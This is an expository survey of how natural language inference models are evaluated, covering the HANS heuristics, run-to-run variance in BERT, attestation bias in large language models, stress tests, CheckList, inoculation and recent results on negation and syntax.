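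| Constituent | It is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. The researchers counted how often each heuristic gives the right label in MultiNLI's training data, and the counts for the broader heuristics include the narrower cases.

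| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions may not stop a model from relying on the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by learning a second shallow rule about negation.

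Only 2,419 of the 392,702 MultiNLI training pairs (0.6%) have full lexical overlap, so the strict heuristics would barely affect a model's score on MultiNLI. A looser version is much more useful to a model, since the large-overlap pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava found covers over a third of the entailed examples. A model might learn that more overlap makes entailment more likely, and then apply this to the full-overlap pairs in HANS.

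For each heuristic, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote five templates on which it is right and five on which it is wrong. One of the latter is

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V,

where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". With 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. The pairs for a broader heuristic exclude those that fall under a narrower one, so the lexical-overlap pairs contain no subsequences.

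HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in these pairs. Suppose the premise is "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge." The hypothesis could be neutral, since the actor may have helped the judge too. But a reader might also take the premise to suggest that the actor did not help, which would make the hypothesis a contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI still choose among three labels, so both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment. A model that guesses evenly among the three labels will get 33% of the entailed pairs and 67% of the others right, for an average of 50%.

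### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested four models trained on MultiNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT was pretrained on a large amount of other text.

| Correct label in HANS | Heuristic | DAM | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Lexical overlap | 99% | 98% | 96% | 95% |
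| Entailment | Subsequence | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Entailment | Constituent | 97% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| Non-entailment | Lexical overlap | 1% | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| Non-entailment | Subsequence | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Non-entailment | Constituent | 3% | 1% | 11% | 16% |
| (MultiNLI test set) | | 72% | 77% | 67% | 84% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT's accuracy averages about 55% over the six groups, so this systematic error would look like guessing without a breakdown by label.

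BERT's few successes were uneven across sentence structures. It recognised 39% of the non-entailments in which the hypothesis turns two people joined by "and" into subject and object, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It recognised none in which the hypothesis exchanged subject and object. It correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from an "if" clause or similar clause, but none taken from the accompanying main clause, even though "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not establish that the lawyer danced.

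### The same model trained 100 times

These figures come from one training run per model, and another run can give very different results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top and the random order of the training examples.

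| Test items | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS non-entailments, lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS non-entailments, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS non-entailments, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object exchanged (part of lexical overlap) | 0% | 19% | 66% |

On MultiNLI, the runs even tended to agree on individual items. All 100 gave the right label for the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and a wrong label for another 526. The MultiNLI score therefore did not reveal that the models had learned different things about word order.

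The variation was greatest for lexical overlap, possibly because MultiNLI supports this heuristic less strongly. When subsequences are excluded, as they are in HANS, the heuristic is right for 884 MultiNLI pairs and wrong for 189, an accuracy of 82%. The accuracy for subsequences that are not constituents is 95%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites evidence that the runs fall into two groups, one that uses syntax with some success and one that treats a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. The two groups occupy separate "basins", regions of possible weights where training error is low. The training data evidently does little to favour one basin over the other.

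The main finding about BERT holds across runs, since even the best run got only 14% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right. More detailed conclusions depend on the run. The original run never recognised a swap of subject and object, but another run of the same model did so two thirds of the time.

Comparisons between methods are also risky. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points. For two single runs of the same method, the difference would have a standard deviation of

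√2 × 12 ≈ 17 points,

so even a gap of 30 points could be due to chance. Averaging ten runs would reduce the margin of error for one method to about 7 points. Researchers still often use fewer. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a version of BERT to avoid the cues from their search and report 54.3% ± 18.9 on these pairs over three runs, compared with 9.5% ± 9.8 for ordinary training. If 18.9 is the standard deviation, the 95% interval for the new method's mean runs from about 7% to 100%.

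### Language models on HANS

We can infer little from the MultiNLI counts about a language model that answers from a prompt, because it has not been trained specifically on MultiNLI's labels. Its errors may follow the same pattern for other reasons, or they may follow a different pattern.

Early results depended heavily on whether the prompt contained solved examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS without examples and 73.2% with several. GPT-2, a much smaller model, stayed near 50% either way. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. They also searched the training data of two of their own models and found hardly any text from HANS, so memorisation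 probably doesn't explain those two models' results.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, compared GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models on tasks that require attention to syntax, including an NLI task. The training text and the type of supervision explained more of the differences between models than size did, and models pretrained on computer code generalised better.

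*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives results for each heuristic and label. The table shows four of the models tested, prompted without examples. Each cell gives accuracy on entailed pairs, then accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
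| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |

Llama 2 shows the same pattern as BERT on subsequences and constituents. Mistral makes more mistakes on entailed pairs than on non-entailed ones, the opposite of what the heuristics predict, so its low scores are not evidence that it follows them. Gemini-Pro resists the lexical overlap heuristic but often accepts a subsequence of the premise as entailed. Told that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, it concluded that the professor had recommended them, and explained that the hypothesis restated the premise.

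Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on shortcuts more. This holds for Llama 2 when the prompt contains three examples from MultiNLI. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs fell from 75.3% for the smallest model to 48.5% for the middle one and 3.6% for the largest. But without examples, the largest model did far better than the middle one on subsequences and constituents. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs from 80.0% to 94.0%, but lowered it on the non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

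*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. Adding a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MultiNLI score to 75%. The representations exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so GPT-4o rejected entailment more often. This raised the HANS score because HANS was built to contain pairs that have high word overlap but are not entailments. A higher overall HANS score can therefore come from a different bias instead of better reading.

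Researchers can detect such a shift if they also report how often a model answers "entailment". Let a be the total accuracy and q the share of "entailment" answers. Since half of the HANS pairs are entailments,

accuracy on entailed pairs = a + q − 0.5,

accuracy on non-entailed pairs = a − q + 0.5.

Min, Yang and Wein also trained BERT ten times. On HANS, it averaged 52% accuracy and answered "entailment" 94.7% of the time. Those figures imply about 97% accuracy on the entailed pairs and 7% on the others, nearly the same pattern as in 2019.

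Scores in recent work range from near chance to well above it. BERT trained on MultiNLI still scored only 52.4% in Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 study, and Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). GPT-4's results in the table average about 90%, although the prompts and samples differ from those in the GPT-4o study. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are both old now, so current models may score higher.

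### Answering from memory instead of the premise

Language models learn many facts from their training text, so another possible heuristic is to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is one of those facts, whatever the premise says. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. They tested for it in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Since they could not search all the training text, they asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and used the answer to estimate whether the hypothesis was attested in that text.

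Their main test kept the hypothesis and changed the premise. For example, one original pair has the premise that George Bush was the Governor of Texas and the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. The new premise is only that he resided in Texas, so the correct label changes to non-entailment. On the changed pairs, the models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if they considered the hypothesis attested. A manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis, so some of these "errors" were correct answers. That would explain the difference only if such pairs were much more common among the attested hypotheses.

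A second test changed the names and kept the correct label. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds when "India" is replaced with "Helsinki" and "rice" with "Granny Smith apples". The table shows the share of true entailments that each model recognised.

| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
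| Placeholders, such as "location X" | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare real names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common real names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names as an index to what they remember. The results for common names fit this well, since all three models did worse with them than with rare names. The placeholder results support it less consistently, since LLaMA lost only 1.5 points without real names.

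The researchers also divided the original pairs by whether attestation pointed to the correct label. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the pairs where it did and 10.8 on the others. Placeholders reduced this gap from 74 points to 48, which is good evidence that memory of particular names caused part of it. The gap also depends on the dataset, as PaLM's was 48 points on these pairs but 4 on the first RTE challenge.

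McKenna and colleagues tested a second heuristic, answering "entailment" if the premise's wording is rarer than the hypothesis's. This often works because specific words, such as "sprint", tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, such as "run". When they replaced names with placeholders and changed premises at random, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment that fitted this rule. On the original pairs, the models scored about 10 points lower when the rule gave the wrong label.

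*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias with the hypothesis-only cues found in NLI datasets. Both let a model answer without the premise, but the cues come from how people wrote the dataset, while attestation bias comes from pretraining. Better-written hypotheses would therefore not remove attestation bias, and a classifier trained only on hypotheses might not detect it.

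Later studies of related heuristics have had mixed results. Belief bias is the tendency to accept a conclusion because it is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested models on judging whether conclusions followed from two premises. Six models were right more than 95% of the time, so they showed little belief bias if the test contains many believable but invalid conclusions. Five models scored below 70%, including Llama 3.2 1B at 51.9%.

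*Caliper* (2026) replaced familiar nouns in questions about causes and consequences, and the average accuracy of nine frontier models fell by 29.6 points on one benchmark and 18.0 on another. The drop shows that accuracy depends on familiar words, but not that the models use an invalid heuristic, because a familiar word can carry information needed for the answer. For example, a reader has to know that a dropped object is glass to judge whether it will break. The name swaps of McKenna and colleagues are a cleaner test because "exports tons of" entails "exports" for any country and any product.

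### Other explanations for a failure

A model can fail on HANS without following a heuristic. It may instead lack the syntactic ability to tell who did what. DAM certainly lacks this ability, because it receives no information about word order. This explanation is less likely for BERT. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite work in which BERT matched verbs with their subjects, which requires distinguishing subject from object to some degree. They argue that BERT had this information but that training on MultiNLI did not teach it how the information bears on inference. BERT's near-perfect scores after further training on HANS-like pairs also fit this view.

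Researchers can also change the model's internal processing. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* identifies components of Gemma 3 1B that help it link separated parts of a sentence, such as "who" and "advised" in "the author who the judge advised". Strengthening these components by half raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and weakening them by a fifth lowered it to 51.6%. These shifts suggest that weak syntactic processing contributes to the model's failures on HANS, but they are too small to explain most of them.

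Models may also fail because few people write sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced", which is the mismatch with the training data that Schlegel and colleagues warn about. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen reduced this problem by using only plausible combinations of nouns and verbs. Where an item depended on a verb's grammar, they chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. They also tested BERT on comparisons from another dataset, with different vocabulary. BERT correctly classified all the entailments but only 28% of the short non-entailments and 26% of the long ones, so the error is not limited to the HANS templates.

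Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" for any short, odd pair would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. Control pairs that use HANS's vocabulary but have little overlap, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The senators danced", would distinguish the two, because only the first model would answer "entailment".

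A third possibility is that the items are ambiguous or difficult. People recruited through Mechanical Turk got 76% of a sample of HANS right, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 participants for missing a control question. Three linguists got 97%. Some of the sentences are known to mislead readers. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people answer that Jerry played the violin.

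But the Mechanical Turk participants were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain the models' one-sided errors or scores near zero. It is a more plausible explanation for the errors of a model like GPT-4, whose 73.5% on non-entailed subsequences is close to the human figure. Comparing models and people template by template would show whether they misread the same sentences.

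### What a good score rules out

A model that does well on both labels in HANS probably does not follow the three heuristics, at least in sentences of this kind, but it may still follow others. The sentences in HANS are about unnamed doctors, lawyers and senators, so the hypotheses are not facts that a model could remember, and a model with a strong attestation bias could get a perfect score.

A model that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 recognised all the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, but its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added an irrelevant true statement with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis.

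## Stress tests for single language skills

Stress tests are built around a skill that readers need, such as understanding negation or comparing numbers. Unlike tests such as HANS, which target a rule that a model might be following, they require no hypothesis about how the model answers. Researchers generate many items that depend on the skill and compare a model's score on them with its score on an ordinary test set. A large drop shows that the model has trouble with these items, but not why. A model can fail a negation test because it ignores "not", because it overreacts to it, or because of something else in the sentences.

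### Six tests based on a model's errors

The term "stress test" comes from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). Naik and colleagues chose which skills to test by reading a sample of MultiNLI pairs that one of the best networks of the time had mislabelled. Word overlap seemed to explain 29% of the errors, negation 13%, antonyms 5%, numbers 4%, and long premises and faulty grammar 3% each. Of the remaining errors, 12% involved world knowledge, 6% involved ambiguous items, and 26% had no visible cause. They then built an automatic test for each of the first six categories, although the grammar test covers only spelling.

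| Group | Test | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Antonyms | Replace a word with its opposite | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" |
| Competence | Numbers | Change a number or add "more than" or "less than" | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" / "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" (shortened) |
| Distraction | Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" |
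| Distraction | Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" |
| Distraction | Length | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | |
| Noise | Spelling | Swap two letters in a word, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard | "I saw Tipper with him at teh movie" |

The distraction tests rely on a simple piece of logic. If T is a statement that is true in every situation, then

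premise and T = premise, and hypothesis and T = hypothesis,

so adding T to either sentence leaves the correct label unchanged. People coped with these odd sentences. Their labels matched the official ones for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, about as often as on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

The table shows accuracy on the matched data for four published networks and two simple baselines. Guessing gives 33%.

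| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked encoder | 74.2% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7% | 11.6% | 30.3% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 36.4% | 30.2% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
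| BiLSTM (baseline) | 70.2% | 13.2% | 31.3% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Summed word vectors (baseline) | 63.5% | 6.3% | 30.3% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |

Every model did worse on every test. The antonym scores are mostly far below chance, which suggests a systematic error. The correct label for every antonym pair is "contradiction", but the two sentences differ by only one word, and on average 86% of the models' errors were "entailment". On the number test, 78% of the errors shared by the best and worst models were also false entailments.

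The distraction tests produced a different kind of error, false predictions of "neutral". The "word overlap" test adds words to the hypothesis, which lowers its overlap with the premise. This led InferSent to wrongly predict "neutral" more often, with such predictions making up 35% of its errors on ordinary pairs and 86% on this test. Naik and colleagues found no increase in false contradictions on the negation test, although one would be expected if the models associated "not" with contradiction. The additional errors on that test were also false predictions of "neutral".

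Misspellings lowered the stacked encoder's score by 23 points and InferSent's by 12, but the other models' scores by only three to five. Naik and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' designs. The two models that lost the most depend heavily on stored vectors for whole words. The gated-attention encoder also builds word vectors from letters, and the remaining three average or sum over all the words, which reduces the effect of a single typo.

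### Changing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, used sentences much closer to the training data than those with appended tautologies. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word or short phrase to make each hypothesis, using only words that also occur in that training set. For example, the pair "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar" is a contradiction, given SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Crowd workers checked the labels of all 8,193 pairs. People found the new pairs easier than SNLI's own, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

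| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI test set | One-word changes |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Stacked encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |

KIM is a version of ESIM that also uses WordNet, a database of relations between words. Its much smaller drop suggests that the other models mainly lacked information about word meanings.

However, 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would get 87.4%, more than any of these models. Overall accuracy on this set is therefore hard to interpret without a breakdown. ESIM was right on 99.7% of the pairs with synonyms, where the answer is entailment, but Glockner and colleagues doubt that it recognised the synonyms. It may have answered "entailment" because the sentences were almost identical.

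On contradictions, ESIM's accuracy depended on what it had seen in training. It scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in photo captions, 25.4% on countries and 3.3% on planets. Glockner and colleagues also counted how many contradictions in the training data had the same word in the premise and the same replacement in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with the word pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
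|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM could evidently learn that two words are mutually exclusive, but it mostly had to learn each pair separately. This limitation is hard to see on the SNLI test set because it tends to contain the same word pairs that are frequent in the training set.

### When a more specific sentence follows

Monotonicity reasoning is inference based on replacing a phrase with a more general or more specific one. Using a more general phrase usually preserves truth. For example, "All workers joined for a French dinner" entails "All workers joined for a dinner". In the subject of that sentence, however, a more specific phrase preserves truth, so the sentence also entails "All *new* workers joined for a French dinner". Linguists call the position of "French dinner" upward entailing and that of "workers" downward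 entailing. Words such as "no", "few", "if" and "without" also create downward entailing positions, and a second such word reverses the direction again.

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduces MED, a test set of 5,382 sentence pairs labelled entailment or non-entailment. Crowd workers produced most of the pairs by making a marked phrase more specific, and the rest come from linguistics publications and older test sets.

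| Model | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more frequent label | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| ESIM, trained on SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% |

BERT's score of 22.8% would be expected if it rejects hypotheses that add detail, which is usually correct in upward positions and wrong in downward ones. MultiNLI has few examples that could correct this habit, since Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in its training set.

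The last row adds about 36,000 automatically generated examples from a companion dataset, *HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019). BERT's downward score rose by 47 points, but the model had not learned how the directions combine. MED contains 240 pairs in which two downward words cancel out. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". Accuracy on these pairs fell from 74.2% to 28.7% after the additional training. BERT seems to have learned to reverse its answer when a sentence contains a downward word, even if a second one cancels the first.

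BERT also failed to distinguish "few" from "a few", giving the same answers when Yanaka and colleagues replaced one with the other. "Few of the books had typical readers" means that most did not, while "a few" means only that some did, and the two support inferences in opposite directions.

### CheckList

Each of these sets covers skills that its designers happened to choose. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a more systematic method, CheckList, which they borrowed from software testing. The tester draws up a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, order of events and the reference of pronouns. Its columns are three types of test:

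- **Minimum functionality tests** are short, simple items with known answers, usually generated from a template.
- **Invariance tests** change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as introducing a typo.
- **Directional expectation tests** change the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message about an airline should not make a program rate it as more positive.

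Researchers can run invariance and directional tests on unlabelled text, because these tests compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input. But a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass an invariance test.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model with an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD. The table shows some of the minimum functionality tests.

| Passage | Question | BERT's answer | Failure rate of the test |
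|---|---|---|---|
| "Jacob is shorter than Kimberly." | "Who is taller?" | Jacob | 67.3% |
| "There is a tiny purple box in the room." | "What size is the box?" | purple | 82.4% |
| "Logan became a farmer before Danielle did." | "Who became a farmer last?" | Logan | 82.9% |
| "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." | "Who is a writer?" | Aaron | 67.5% |
| "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." | "Who is not an actor?" | Mark | 100% |
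| "Richard bothers Elizabeth." | "Who is bothered?" | Richard | 60.8% |

If each question counts as one case, guessing between two people would fail about half the time. A failure rate of 60.8% may then result mostly from guessing, whereas a rate of 100% suggests that the model consistently ignored the "not" in the question and looked for the word "actor".

One template also exposed an unintended spurious correlation between sex and occupation. When the passage said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, BERT identified the man as the doctor in 89.1% of cases. When the sexes were swapped, it wrongly identified the woman as the doctor in only 3.2%. For "secretary", the bias was toward the woman.

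CheckList also helps testers think of things to test. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in natural language processing two hours to look for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found 2.2 serious faults on average, those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, so the benefit of the list is much clearer than the benefit of the templates.

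### Missing skill or unfamiliar text

Questions in SQuAD rarely take the form "Who is not an actor?". BERT may have failed because it can't handle negation, or because two-sentence passages about Aaron and Mark are unlike anything in its training set. The main difficulty with stress tests is that they change the skill and the kind of text at the same time. A difference between the processes that produced the training and test data is called a distribution shift, and it can lower scores even on items that require no new skill.

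A control that has the same odd form but doesn't require the skill can separate the two effects. The tests by Naik and colleagues happen to include one. The phrase "and true is true" is about as strange as "and false is not true" but contains no negation. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 23.3 points with the negated phrase and 17.2 points with the other, so about three quarters of the drop on the "negation" test appears without any negation.

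More recently, *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) used current slang as the irrelevant addition, appending expressions such as "no cap" or "deadass" to SNLI hypotheses. It also tested replacing words with emoji, alone and combined with the slang. The models included RoBERTa and the much smaller ELECTRA, both trained on SNLI, and GPT-4o-mini, which answered from a prompt.

| Model | Original | Slang expression added | Emoji | Everything combined |
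|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 89.1% | 80.2% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.9% | 86.3% | 83.0% | 81.6% |

The added expressions often led ELECTRA to predict "contradiction", although they don't affect whether one sentence follows from another. Emoji caused a similar drop because ELECTRA's tokenizer, the component that splits text into known units, has no entries for them. In 93.6% of the emoji examples, at least one symbol reached the model only as "unknown". Converting the emoji back into words raised ELECTRA's accuracy to 88.7%, almost its original score. Neither failure is evidence about ELECTRA's ability to do inference.

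Aluguvelly reports that training on examples with similar slang expressions works better than filtering the expressions out (89.4% compared with 82.4%), and says this is because the slang is unfamiliar. The filter supposedly removes every slang expression, but that would restore the original sentences and the original 89% accuracy. It evidently missed many, so the comparison is not a fair test of filtering.

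### Inoculation

If a model fails a stress test only because its training data lacked such items, a few of them should be enough to fix the problem. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a diagnostic method:

1. Train a model on the original dataset, and score it on both the original test set and the challenge set.
2. Continue training it on a small number of challenge examples, up to 1,000 in their experiments.
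3. Score it again on both test sets, using challenge examples that it has not seen.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" distinguishes three outcomes and applies its method to five of the six stress tests by Naik and colleagues and to SQuAD passages with added distractor sentences.

| Challenge score | Original score | Interpretation | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays the same | Gap in the training data | Word overlap, negation |
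| Stays low | Stays the same | Limit of the model | Spelling, length |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | Difference between the two datasets | Numbers, SQuAD with distractors |

On the word-overlap and negation tests, training ESIM on just 100 more examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, closed more than 90% of the performance gap. This fits the view that ESIM did poorly mainly because the tautologies were unfamiliar.

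ESIM also needed only 100 examples to close the gap on the number test, which is more surprising because a network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues explain this by cues left by the way the test was generated. Three simple rules that never compare two numbers solve 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs (82%). As Liu and colleagues state them, the rules predict contradiction if "more than" or "less than" appears in neither sentence, entailment if it appears in the premise, and neutral if it appears in the hypothesis. (Naik and colleagues' description of how they built the pairs implies the reverse for entailment and neutral.) A stress test can thus contain spurious correlations of its own, and a model that passes it after training on its examples may have learned only these.

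The interpretations are less certain than they appear in the table. A result labeled "limit of the model" could also be due to 1,000 examples being too few. On the length challenge set, ESIM scored only 2.5 points below its original score, so there was hardly a gap to close. The method also needs reasonably balanced labels. Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test because every label in it is contradiction, so a model could solve it by always giving that answer.

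The third outcome also occurs outside these sets. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to RoBERTa on an NLI dataset whose premises are tables. Training on a few hundred altered examples raised the model's scores on such examples but lowered its scores on the original test sets.

### Learning a skill or learning a test

A closed gap shows that the model can learn the challenge set, but not that it has learned the skill. Naik and colleagues had earlier retrained the BiLSTM on MultiNLI plus a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its score on ordinary pairs. When they changed the test phrase to "and green is not red", accuracy fell to 49.0%, so the model had learned to ignore only the original phrase.

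Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, made this kind of check part of the method. They varied the training and test examples separately, so that a model had to apply the same skill to different material. They generated hundreds of thousands of pairs from 58 templates based on MultiNLI sentences and tested BERT on two skills:

- **Dative alternation:** "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". Contradictions came from dropping the object, as when lending Italy some land becomes lending Italy.
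- **Comparing numbers:** a marriage that lasted more than seven years lasted more than two years, and did not last less than five.

BERT trained only on MultiNLI accepted 99.9% of the true datives but rejected only 2.3% of the false ones, the same one-sided pattern as on HANS. On numbers, it recognised only 1.7% of the neutral pairs. Further training on 4,000 examples for datives and about 10,000 for numbers fixed both problems, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2 points and up to 6.5 points respectively. By the standard of Liu and colleagues, this improvement suggests a gap in the training data rather than a limit of the model.

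Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. The sentence templates stayed the same. Accuracy remained below 70% even after 20,000 examples and had stopped improving. They conclude that BERT had mostly memorised which of two particular numbers is larger. That would not have been hard, because 20 numbers form only

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

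For datives, the verb made little difference, and BERT handled verbs missing from the additional training. Sentence structure mattered more. BERT did worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones.

Contrary to the inoculation result, Rozen and colleagues attribute the result on numbers to an inherent weakness of the model. This conclusion may be too strong. When they used the full range from 2 to 999, BERT became almost perfect after 100,000 examples. That range contains 497,503 pairs of numbers, so if the examples covered it evenly, BERT must have correctly compared many pairs it had never seen. It could apparently learn to compare numbers within the range it was trained on, but did not extend this to new ranges. Whether that counts as a gap in the data or a limit of the model depends on how far one expects a learner to generalise.

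### Results for recent language models

In a pilot study for *LOGicalThought* (2025), newer language models reached 90% to 95% on existing NLI benchmarks with basic prompts, which leaves little room for improvement. Stress tests of recent models use new items, so their results are not directly comparable with those from 2018 and 2019, but several test the same skills.

Simple negation is no longer a general obstacle, even for small models. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested seven openly available models on pairs such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA". Unlike older tests, theirs separates whether the sentences describe the same event from whether they agree about it. If the claim is about PlaceB, the answer should be "cannot be determined", with or without a "not". Three of the models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B,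 were more than 85% accurate on every part of the test.

The other four stayed below 60% when the events did not match. At least part of their difficulty was therefore recognising that nothing follows, which is also where BERT failed on numbers. Llama 3.1 8B still has a related problem on HANS. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that it scored 98.9% on entailments and 42.3% on non-entailments.

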